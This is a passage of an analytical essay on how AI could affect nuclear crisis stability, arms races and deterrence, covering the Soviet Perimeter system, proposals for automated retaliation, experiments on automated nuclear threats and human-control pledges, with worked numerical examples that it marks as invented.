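One solution is to add a fourth category, accident risk. Simpler systems, better locks and more testing can help prevent a faulty launch order, but making missiles harder to destroy would not. A separate category would also cover a dispute about AI that has little to do with either side's incentives. According to normal accident theory, complicated systems with closely linked parts will sometimes fail in unforeseen ways. Horowitz explains that people who think luck prevented accidental nuclear war during the Cold War will see adding AI as inherently risky, while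 those who credit planning and training may consider the risk manageable.

The alternative is to widen the definition of crisis stability to cover every nuclear war that neither side wanted, which is close to Horowitz's definition. This usefully keeps accidents connected to the crises that make them more likely. In Payne's games, accidents could happen only after a model had reached the level of nuclear threats, and their probability rose from 5 to 15 percent as the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation increased. Real crises can have a similar effect if states disperse their missiles. But a definition this wide would also cover a war started by a faulty order when there was no crisis, and officials might then expect measures that reduce fear to prevent such a war.

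A more useful question is whether anyone launched because they believed an attack was coming or under way. If so, the launch was a failure of crisis stability, even if the belief came from a software error or a forged signal. The false-alarm example supports this, because the same alarm led to a mistaken strike at a critical probability of 0.4 and to none at 0.8. Making forces harder to destroy can therefore prevent some launches of this kind. If nobody held such a belief, the launch belongs under accident risk, although a crisis can raise that risk too. An automatic launch after a false alarm would be harder to classify, because the system would react to signs of an attack without anyone having to believe them.

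## Automated retaliation and promises of human control

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating nuclear retaliation. By the mid-1980s it had developed Perimeter, a system for getting a launch order to its missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Russia apparently still uses it. There is only weak evidence for the widespread belief that Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", could start a nuclear war by itself.

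### How Perimeter worked

Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). If the early-warning system reported an attack, the leaders would hold a conference call and could send a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for a launch order. They did not have to be certain of the attack to send this command, because it did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could choose not to respond, and they might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

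The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone. Perimeter's command missiles could then broadcast the order directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) gave a more alarming account, based on interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. In his version, the General Staff would send part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, where a small team would carry out some mechanical procedures. The rest was automatic. If instruments detected nearby nuclear explosions and a break in contact with the General Staff, the equipment would compose a launch order and transmit it to the command missiles, which would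 then launch. The Soviet Union tested the final steps of this process on 13 November 1984. A command missile fired from southern Russia relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

The test showed that an order could reach a missile and launch it without the local crew, but not whether a person had to decide to send the order. Podvig makes this distinction in the comments on a blog post, *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), and says that Blair confused the two questions. The post also describes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party department responsible for the arms industry, who complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. He seems unlikely to have written this if the country had tested such a system a few months earlier. Podvig concludes that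 the idea lacked support among the leaders and that Soviet forces never operated this way.

Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve command post had. They might have had to judge the situation themselves, or they might have had standing orders to launch once the conditions were met. If they had standing orders, their presence would have added little protection against a mistake.

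There are also two explanations of Perimeter's purpose. One is that it would deter an American attack on the Soviet leadership. The other comes from two Soviet veterans, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, who said in a Wired article quoted by the blog post *Perimeter, again* that the system was meant to restrain their own side, because leaders who were sure of retaliation would not feel they had to launch early in a crisis. The second explanation fits the secrecy better, because a secret system could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter an enemy that had never heard of it. Belyakov's proposal, by contrast, included notifying the adversary when the automatic system was switched on, which deterrence would have required.

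Perimeter could launch only the missiles that survived an attack. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, told the news agency Interfax that Russia might turn to pre-emption if the United States put missiles in Europe, according to a translation in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. The same report said Russia had modernised Perimeter, so having the system evidently does not settle whether to wait for an attack before launching.

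### The case for an American system

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system because its leaders had less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one might escape detection. Such weapons could destroy parts of the American command system before the president had given an order.

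Lowther and McGiffin considered three other responses. The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept many deaths before it responded. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast or stealthy weapons near its rivals, hoping that shared danger would lead them to negotiate, although this would fail if one of them refused.

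Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. The system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the launch. They acknowledged that AI often fails, that it cannot learn nuclear war by practising as it learned the board game Go, and that it might reduce the time pressure only slightly. They cared more about showing that existing plans ignored the problem than about winning support for this option. O'Brien (2019) replied the next month in *Whither Skynet?*, arguing against an American Dead Hand.

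Perimeter's operators had to confirm nuclear explosions before a launch, whereas the proposed American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. This difference matters a great deal for crisis stability because a false alarm could be enough to cause a launch.

The argument is also stronger for command systems than for weapons. A six-minute missile would not destroy American submarines at sea, so the United States would still have weapons to retaliate with. The danger is that nobody would be left to order their use. One remedy is to authorize commanders in advance to retaliate if they lose contact with their leaders and see signs of nuclear explosions at home. Blair reports that the United States had such arrangements from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. An automated system therefore has to be better than giving commanders this authority.

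### Retaliation when command is fragile

Suppose state B's missiles would probably survive an attack by state A, but its command system might not. In the earlier three-factor model, survival is 0.9, the chance that an order gets through is 0.4, and the leaders' willingness to give it is 0.9. The chance of retaliation is then about 0.32, too low to deter A, which would gain 50 from an attack and lose 100 if B retaliated. If automation raised the last two figures to 0.95, the chance of retaliation would be about 0.81, well above the 0.5 that B needs. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.)

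| B's command system | Enough weapons survive | Order gets through | Willingness | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Reliable links, human decision | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Fully automated | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from getting the order through. B could get most of that improvement by building command missiles like Perimeter's and leaving the decision to an officer in a bunker. Automating the decision adds only 0.04.

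Automating the decision would raise the chance of retaliation far more where leaders might not want to carry out their threat. In the earlier example of B promising to defend an ally with nuclear weapons, A saw only a 0.2 chance that B's leaders would keep the promise, and the overall chance of retaliation was 0.19. If a machine raised that 0.2 to 0.95, the overall chance would be 0.89. States whose threats seem unreasonable, including threats meant to protect a conquest, may therefore gain the most from automating the decision.

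The system deters A only if A believes that it exists and is switched on. If A were unsure, A would have to put the chance above about 36 percent to be deterred. To convince A, B could publish the design or demonstrate the system, but this would also help A look for ways to disable it.

### Waiting longer, with less control

Automated retaliation can give the leaders of the state that has it more reason to wait. Suppose B's leaders receive an alarm. If it is false, launching would start a war, which they count as a loss of 80. If it is real, they lose 100 whatever they do, and they count A going unpunished as a further loss of 30. Launching at once guarantees that A is punished. If the attack is real and they wait, a fragile command system leaves a 0.68 chance that A goes unpunished, which adds an expected loss of about 20. With the automated system, the chance is 0.19 and the added expected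 loss is about 6.

With fragile command, launching at once is better if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 80/(80 + 20), or 0.80. Automation raises the threshold to 80/(80 + 6), or 0.93. An alarm 90 percent likely to be real would therefore lead to a launch with fragile command but not with automation. This is the effect Yarynich and Zheleznyakov described. Again, reliable links and a human decision would raise the threshold nearly as much, to about 0.92.

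A also has less to gain from attacking B's leaders and transmitters, since this would no longer prevent retaliation.

Automated retaliation may leave leaders unable to stop a mistaken launch. Suppose a system launches if it detects explosions and loses contact with the leadership. Its sensors wrongly report explosions on one day in 1,000, and its links to the leaders fail on one day in 100. If these faults are independent, both occur on one day in 100,000, which gives a risk of about 0.03 percent over a 30-day crisis. But a single event could meet both launch conditions, such as an accidental nuclear explosion near the capital or an intruder taking over the network that carries both signals. If such an event had a 1-in-10,000 chance each day, the risk over the crisis would be about 0.3 percent. An officer who caught nine out of ten of these errors would reduce it to about 0.03 percent.

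A system that acted on warning alone would be more dangerous. With one false alarm every 1,000 days, it would have a 3 percent chance of launching by mistake during the same crisis.

Such a launch would be a failure of crisis stability if leaders had activated the system because they feared an attack. Their fear would be part of the cause, even though nobody believed the final alarm. The launch would be classed as an accident risk if the system ran all the time.

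### Fewer missiles, or two machines

A state with fragile command can't make retaliation much more likely by buying missiles. Even if all of B's weapons were certain to survive, the chance of retaliation would rise only from 0.32 to 0.36. With the automated system, A would still be deterred if the chance that enough of B's weapons survive fell to about 0.55. B could therefore manage with fewer missiles, or leave some improvements in A's forces unanswered. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that planners expected only about 15 percent of mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A state can tolerate such losses only if the launch order reaches the surviving launchers.

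Rivals might also automate their own forces in response. If A did so and each side's system had a 0.1 percent chance of launching by mistake in a year, the chance of a mistaken launch would roughly double. Each system would also respond to the other's mistake, so one error could become a full exchange before anyone intervened. The arms race would already be unstable by Acton's definition when B automated its forces out of fear of a first strike. It would become unstable by the Office of Technology Assessment's definition if A's response was likely to provoke another from B.

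There is little evidence that this would happen. Lowther and McGiffin mention Perimeter as a precedent, but they want an American system because of the speed of new missiles. American planners seem to have responded to similar fears by giving commanders more authority.

### Experiments on automated threats

Automated threats have rarely, if ever, played a part in a real crisis, so *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested reactions to an imaginary one. Its three experiments in the United Kingdom involved 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024.

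The scenario was a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All participants first read that President Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to launch missiles or send strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. They then read a version in which Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO did either.

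Putin kept control of the launch in one form of this explicit threat, while in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if the early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both forms, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the second it also confirmed that the automated system was on. Members of the public saw one form, chosen at random, and the MPs saw both in random order.

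The wording of the first experiment stated outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement from the other two experiments to make them harder tests, since a real system might include an override.

After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support Britain using missiles or strike aircraft, which measured the threat's effectiveness.

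Making the threat explicit had a clear effect, and a more consistent one than automation. In the first experiment, 35 percent of participants thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 percent.

| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
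|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to defying the threat | Higher (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | Higher, not significant | 0.18 higher on a seven-point scale |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 34 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the human-controlled threat and 39 percent after the automated one. Automation barely changed their estimate, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Putin when the threat was automated.

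Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to work by making nuclear use seem more likely. A machine does not weigh the consequences of carrying out a threat, so a leader who hands it the decision is like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws away the steering wheel. The results for MPs do not fit this explanation. Even in the first public experiment, perceived credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two other explanations for the MPs' results, which the experiments did not test. MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or they may have thought it easier to justify backing down to an unprecedented machine.

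The researchers conclude that automated threats can have advantages in limited circumstances, which could tempt states to build such systems. They stress that this is a reason to prepare for the danger, not a recommendation. They also consider the incentive somewhat limited because MPs, who have more direct influence on policy, did not find automated threats more credible.

The MPs' result warrants caution because the sample was small and each MP could compare the two threats directly. Every participant also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to decide whether Putin was bluffing, and an automated threat it doubted might be no more frightening than an ordinary one.

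The threat in the experiment was also meant to protect an invasion, not to punish a nuclear attack. The results are therefore better evidence of whether automation could help a state get away with a conventional war than of whether it would secure a second strike. A system that launched in response to aircraft would also badly damage crisis stability, since a mistaken radar track could trigger a nuclear attack before any nuclear weapon had been used.

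The first experiment partly addresses arms racing. Explicit threats made people more willing to significantly increase military spending and less willing to support nuclear disarmament than the vague warning did. Automation made no significant difference to either. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may be because the explicit threat had already moved opinion nearly as far as it could go.

### Nuclear weapons without crews

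A state can also automate the vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean without a crew. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, give several reasons a state might want such weapons. Uncrewed aircraft could stay in the air for a long time as a signal or a reserve, and uncrewed torpedoes could evade defences on their own, which might make retaliation more secure. A government that feared a coup might also prefer weapons that a few trusted people could control.

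The same paper warns that an enemy could hack an uncrewed weapon, or that the weapon could escape its owner's control. In the model, an uncrewed weapon might be more likely to survive but less likely to receive an order. If B replaced crewed submarines with uncrewed ones and survival rose from 0.9 to 0.99, but the chance of receiving an order fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of retaliation would fall from 0.73 to 0.62. B could program the vehicles to attack unless they regularly received a signal to hold. This would make the threat of retaliation credible again, but a broken antenna could block the signal and start a war.

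Crews can repair equipment, question a strange order or report that they are in trouble. They can also disobey, so a dictator who fears a coup might prefer uncrewed weapons. Those weapons could be more dangerous if somebody forged an order, because no crew would be there to question it.

Poseidon's effect on a crisis depends partly on its speed. Lowther and McGiffin list it among the weapons that could disable the American command system before the United States responded. But at an illustrative speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a torpedo would take 60 hours to cover 6,000 kilometres, too slow to be much use against missiles that could launch within minutes. It might still reach a coastal target undetected. The greater risk may be that its owner sends it out early in a crisis and then cannot recall it, or that a rival finds the torpedo near its own coast and assumes that an attack has begun.

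A slow weapon aimed at coastal cities could have a mild effect on arms racing, because it does not threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. It also gets around missile defences without adding to the number of missiles. But a rival could respond with more undersea sensors, which might also help it find crewed submarines.

Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept the most risk from automation when they doubt their ability to retaliate. If so, a state could hand some control of its missiles to automated systems because an adversary has become better at tracking them. Reassuring that state that it could still retaliate might do more to keep people in charge than arguing with it about software reliability.

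### What promises of human control cover

In a working paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz count these four countries as having made such commitments, but not Russia, which owns Perimeter.

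The 2022 wording is broader because it covers actions that inform a decision. It could apply to software that interprets a radar track or summarises intelligence for a president, whereas a president could satisfy the Biden–Xi statement by approving whatever the software recommended.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, does not quote him mentioning nuclear weapons, although a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*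 (2026), is more general and says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. The meeting also produced no wider limits on AI. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump opposed global regulation.

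The two leaders may have extended the principle from nuclear decisions to all major military operations, but neither has said what counts as human involvement or how anyone would check for it. Bessent's version could also cover systems in which a person examines the evidence for ten minutes, presses a button when a light comes on, or approves a list of automatic responses months before a war. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal could meet the weakest of these standards, because the president would have chosen the responses in advance.

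If Podvig is right about Perimeter, a person in the chain of command still had to assess the situation, so the system could be compatible with a promise of human control. In Blair's version, it would break any serious form of that promise. An outsider might not be able to tell the two versions apart, since the difference could be one switch or one line in an officer's instructions.

These promises mainly reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by keeping a person in a position to notice that an alarm makes no sense, as Petrov did in 1983. This protects crisis stability when the mistake comes from fear of an attack, and reduces accident risk when it does not. The benefit depends on the person having time, independent information and permission to refuse. In Skitka's experiments, students often followed a computer aid's wrong instructions even though they were free to ignore it.

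A state that only wants to deter attacks on itself may lose little by keeping its promise of human control. In the fragile-command example, the chance of retaliation was 0.77 with reliable links and a human decision, compared with 0.81 under full automation. The promise is harder to keep for a state that wants to make an otherwise unbelievable threat, because the loss of human control makes the threat work. Such a state would probably announce that it had broken the promise, since the threat works only if others know about the machine.

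A promise of human control does not prevent the instability that tracking software can cause. In the earlier example, software that located B's launchers gave A more reason to strike first and B more reason to build more weapons, although people made every decision. A president who reads a report on the launchers' positions, consults advisers and orders a pre-emptive attack has kept the promise, and so has a government that doubles its arsenal in response.

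To reduce those dangers, states would need limits on tracking or on weapons, forces that are harder to find, or ways to convince each other that no attack is coming. The United States and China took a small step towards such reassurance in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A working channel could help a frightened leader check an alarm or explain a lost drone, whether or not the other side's missiles were under human control.

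## Which disputes about AI come from using different meanings of stability

Two experts may agree about all the facts even though one says that AI undermines stability and the other says that it doesn't. Their dispute is verbal if they would no longer disagree once they used the same definition of stability and considered the same use of AI and the same pair of states.

In the running example, with the weaker version of its tracking software, state A would still have to think an attack 70 percent likely before striking first, but state B would want 111 warheads instead of 100. Two analysts could accept these numbers and still disagree about the software. One, concerned with crisis stability, could call it harmless because it hardly changes A's reasons to strike, while the other, concerned with arms-race stability, could call it destabilising because B would build more weapons.

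Claims have to be compared for the same use of AI, because an author writing about different uses can seem to say opposite things. Sethi and Horowitz each write that AI could give leaders more time to decide and also that it could give them less. The extra time would come from software that analyses warning data sooner, and the lost time mostly from AI that speeds up the fighting.

Predictions about what militaries will accept depend on which pair of states they cover. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers, wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, especially because it would carry nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, Russian sources have speculated about nuclear bombers without crews. A prediction that militaries will keep people aboard could therefore be right for only one of the two countries. Horowitz's account of how trust in a technology changes suggests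 that predictions should also specify a date, since he thinks pessimists and optimists about AI could each be right at different times.

### Three apparent contradictions

Sethi lists four ways in which AI could harm the stability of nuclear deterrence, whereas Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. Most of this disagreement comes from addressing different questions. Sethi's list is largely about fear, while Lalwani and Winter-Levy were discussing whether retaliation would still happen. Both sides give nearly the same answer on whether American software that tracks Chinese missile launchers would make Chinese retaliation less credible. They say an attacker could not be sure of finding everything. Both sides also describe ways the software could make a crisis more dangerous. Sethi thinks the tracked state might keep its weapons on high alert,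 and Lalwani thinks that state might attack satellites to open gaps in coverage.

A second pair of claims concerns arms races. Altmann and Sauer warned in 2017 that autonomous weapons were "bound to foment an arms race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) states that there is no AI arms race. These claims are compatible, because a prediction about autonomous weapons can be correct even if there was no race in AI as a whole four years later. To find a real disagreement, one could apply the Office of Technology Assessment's definition to American and Chinese drones that choose their own targets. Altmann and Sauer would then have to expect each country's purchases to provoke further purchases by the other. Someone could accept this about drones and still deny that it describes AI in general.

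The two works also raise several of the same concerns, including faster warfare and the loss of human control. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* adds that states that believe they are in an arms race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, even if they are not in one. In the terms used here, that is mainly an accident risk.

The third pair is different because agreeing on definitions wouldn't settle the dispute. Pimpale argues that a gap in AI capabilities "can" endanger nuclear deterrence, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy say that AI "probably" won't end it. As worded, these claims are compatible, since something unlikely can still happen. But if all three had to estimate the chance that the United States, with a large lead in AI, could carry out a disarming strike on China in the mid-2030s, they would still disagree about whether AI could make such a strike affordable and whether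 China could cheaply prevent it.

### What eight assessments mean by stability

Authors sometimes define stability broadly but argue about something narrower, or don't define it at all. The same author may also use different terms in different papers. In a 2019 article on autonomous weapons, Horowitz placed strategic stability, crisis instability and wartime escalation under the heading "the stability of deterrence". In another paper that year, Horowitz and colleagues treated "nuclear stability" as part of strategic stability. By 2026, Horowitz was using strategic stability as the main term.

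Other authors differ more widely. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) adopts Acton's definition but concentrates on inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising how its rival will interpret the action. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) discusses strategic stability without defining it. Lonergan defines deterrence instead. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) includes Benjamin Zala's summary of his 2024 article on AI and first-strike incentives.

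| Assessment | Definition used or implied | Kind of stability the argument supports | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, 2019 | "Stability of deterrence" as a heading for crises, escalation and strategic stability | Crisis, with arms races treated separately | Speed and reduced human control matter, but much is uncertain |
| Horowitz, 2026 | Nobody who wants to avoid war feels pressed to strike first | Crisis | The effect depends on states' confidence that they can retaliate |
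| Altmann and Sauer, 2017 | The Office of Technology Assessment's | Arms race, mostly in conventional weapons, and crisis | Autonomous weapons threaten peace and strategic stability |
| Sethi, 2026 | Mutual vulnerability | Mostly crisis | AI can disrupt deterrence stability, though its foundation survives |
| Johnson, 2025 | None | Escalation from conventional fighting | AI threatens strategic stability |
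| Lonergan, 2025 | Credible threats combined with assurances | Deterrence | AI will not have a uniform effect |
| Zala, 2024, in Erskine | Confidence in a second strike (implied) | Crisis and deterrence | AI brings separate risks and some benefits |
| Zatsepina, 2026 | No incentive for first use or for an arms race | Crisis, and competition in AI | More AI does not mean more stability |

Johnson's conclusion goes furthest beyond its argument. He retells the two Taiwan stories from his earlier article with different details. In the first, the accident at sea now leads to a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. The story mentions only China and Taiwan, and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so it is unclear which other state takes part in the exchange. The test requires a pair of nuclear states, so it cannot be applied to this story.

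In the second story, software on an American ship mistakes Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and strikes first. Chinese software then recommends a limited nuclear demonstration to deter the United States from going further. The demonstration is a response to conventional fighting, a motive that Acton's definition excludes. Neither story depends on whether a disarming strike would work or whether the victim could retaliate. The stories could support a warning about escalation, but Johnson warns about strategic stability as a whole.

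AI Frontiers lists arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as three ways AI could make people more likely to choose war. Miscalculation and speed can do this directly. The claim about arms racing needs further argument, because a state that buys more hidden launchers may give its rival less reason to attack. Altmann and Sauer try to supply that argument by claiming that the race would produce weapons that make crises more dangerous.

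Broad definitions also make pessimism easier to defend. By American University's definition, lasting stability requires that states have no incentive to strike first, that crises are manageable, and that arms races don't get out of control. Harm to any one of these is enough to support a pessimistic assessment, so an optimist has to show that all three are safe. If each condition had an independent 0.8 chance of surviving some new use of AI, the chance that all three survived would be 0.51. A reader who saw only the combined figure might think the technology much more dangerous than a reader who saw the separate ones.

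It isn't hard to distinguish the three kinds of stability. In *A New Arms Race and Global Stability*, Gill classes the risks of military AI by the kind they threaten, with a new arms race under arms-race stability, miscalculation by autonomous systems under crisis stability, and a breakthrough in strategic offence or defence under deterrence stability. Gill also found the extent of the AI arms race hard to judge. Algorithms leave no visible trace comparable to a missile test, so each side probably overestimates the other's capabilities.

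### What governments mean

American officials have mostly used "strategic stability" in the narrow sense, which covers only the first use and build-up of nuclear weapons. Russia uses the term much more broadly. In a 2016 joint statement, Russia and China said that a purely military idea of strategic stability, limited to nuclear weapons, was too narrow. They added political conditions, including respect for other states' interests and no interference in their affairs, and objected to the expansion of military alliances.

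Suppose the United States sold AI-guided conventional missiles to an ally near Russia. An American official could say that strategic stability was unaffected because Russian submarines could still retaliate. A Russian official could reply that drawing the ally closer to American forces had already damaged stability. If both used the American official's narrower definition, they could discuss whether the missiles threatened Russian launchers or command posts. Russia would still object to the alliance, but they could treat that as a separate political dispute.

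Chinese specialists have debated whether the concept of strategic stability fits China's relationship with the United States. It grew out of a rivalry between two superpowers that came to have arsenals of similar size, whereas China has about 620 warheads and the United States has roughly 3,700. Some have doubted that the concept suits such an unequal relationship. Others have seen a use for it if it leads Washington to accept that China can retaliate, which American governments have been reluctant to say openly.

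Crisis stability doesn't require equal numbers of warheads, but unequal numbers change the effect AI would have. Suppose China and the United States could each destroy 90 percent of the other's warheads in a first strike and intercept 50 of those that survived. China would have 12 left to retaliate with, and the United States would have 320. The same technology could badly weaken China's threat to retaliate while the American threat stayed credible. An American specialist who says AI preserves mutual deterrence and a Chinese specialist who says it doesn't might each be thinking mainly of their own country's forces.

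Parties that agree on a phrase may still disagree about what it means. Lonergan notes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control means for AI-enabled weapons.

### When software contains one side's idea of deterrence

Zatsepina argues that differences between national ideas of deterrence affect how states build military AI and how their rivals interpret what it does. In English, deterrence means threatening a response so that an opponent won't act. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and includes acting early to limit what an opponent can do. Russia practises strategic deterrence in both peace and war, combining nuclear threats with conventional weapons, diplomacy and information campaigns. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, it aims to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

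People already misread this approach. Zatsepina cites the common Western belief that Russia wants low-yield nuclear weapons because the United States lacks a matching option. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, two specialists in Russian strategy, argue that the strategy does not rest on that idea, and that Moscow expects American restraint because the United States has less at stake in wars near Russia.

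Software could repeat such a mistake quickly and make it look objective. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B means to attack in 5 percent of crises. It puts its missiles on alert in 90 percent of those crises, but also in half of the crises in which it only wants to restrain A. An alert should then raise A's estimate of the chance of attack from 5 percent to about 9 percent. But if A's developers assumed that a state with no plan to attack would go on alert in only 1 crisis in 20, their software would calculate 49 percent. If A's critical probability is 40 percent, it would strike if it believed the software, but wait if it knew the correct figure.

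The software would not have malfunctioned, so an ordinary test for faults might not reveal the problem. Zatsepina argues persuasively that developers need to know what a rival intends by its moves. The argument is weaker as a case against AI, because a human analyst with the same assumption would make the same error, and correcting a program may be easier than changing the minds of a whole staff. Zatsepina makes no claim about which AI systems Russia has put into its nuclear command.

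Correcting the program might not solve the problem. Russian military theory includes "reflexive control", which means shaping what opponents see so that they choose what Russia wants. A state that practised this could study how its rival's software interprets an alert, then stage or conceal one.

### Separating what AI does from what it affects

Zala wants to divide AI's risks by what the AI is used for. *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023), the Australian National University's notice for one of his talks, calls this "disaggregating" the risks. Some come from automation that removes people from the decision to use a weapon. Others come from AI that informs people who still decide, especially through early warning. Zala includes conventional precision missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons in his analysis because they already make nuclear deterrence more fragile.

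Zala's most practical suggestion is to limit what commanders do in response to AI-assisted warnings. If only 9 percent of alarms are real, as with the older warning system in the running example, a state that launched after each alarm would usually start a war by mistake, but it would lose little if it only moved its submarines out of danger after a false alarm. Zala also thinks that software that spots unusual patterns could make states more confident that their retaliatory forces would survive.

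Zatsepina objects that such hopes depend on transparent algorithms, shared rules and mutual trust, which rivals rarely have. This is a serious problem for joint projects such as using AI to verify a treaty. It applies much less to a navy that uses software to protect its own submarines, because the navy doesn't need its rival's cooperation. The rival might still be alarmed if many submarines moved at once.

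Zala's categories work best alongside the three kinds of stability. Early-warning software informs a human decision both when a commander moves a submarine and when a commander launches a missile, but the two decisions have very different effects on a crisis.

Lonergan divides the subject further, arguing that there is "no one 'deterrence' and no one 'military AI'". Deterring a rival from developing an advanced AI, for example, differs from using AI to deter an invasion, and is probably harder because it is unclear which step in the rival's research should bring punishment.

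Following Schelling, Lonergan treats deterrence as a threat combined with an assurance that an opponent who holds back will not suffer anyway. Speed and autonomy could make the threat more credible but weaken the assurance, because the owner of a fast automated system might be unable to stop it. This helps explain how authors can disagree about whether automation strengthens or weakens deterrence.

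The earlier formula for deterrence left the assurance out. Let r again be the chance of retaliation, D the damage from it and G what A would gain by attacking. If q is the chance that B's weapons strike A even though A holds back, the threat works when

(r − q) × D > G.

With full automation, r was 0.81. If A would gain 50 and suffer damage of 100, the threat fails only when q exceeds 0.31, so A would have to think the system extremely unreliable. If A would gain 75 instead, the threshold falls to 0.06. A weak assurance also undermines crisis stability, because a state that expects to be hit whatever it does has more reason to strike first.

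### Disagreements that remain

Even with clear terms, some disputes remain about what the technology can do, including whether hidden missiles will survive. Forecasts are a poor guide to such questions. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to do mathematical research in about 45 years, but they were doing it within ten. He also points out that faster progress isn't always worse, because it could make warning software reliable sooner. Very slow progress would keep militaries from using the software, and the greatest danger would come from software good enough to generate enthusiasm but still unsafe. For tracking software, however, he thinks slower progress is safer.

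Experts also disagree about how much leaders will trust AI. Horowitz expects militaries to be cautious and leaders to avoid limiting their own options. Zatsepina expects leaders under pressure to treat a machine's recommendation as authoritative, particularly if it supports what they already think. Both could be true of the same government, which might buy the software cautiously but trust it too readily when it has ten minutes to use it.

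Rivals' reactions are equally uncertain. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, suggests in Erskine's report that an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. If so, a drone that sank a ship by mistake could cause a worse crisis than a captain who did the same. But a government could conceivably welcome a software fault as an excuse not to retaliate. Better definitions won't settle which reaction is more likely, though experiments with officials might help.

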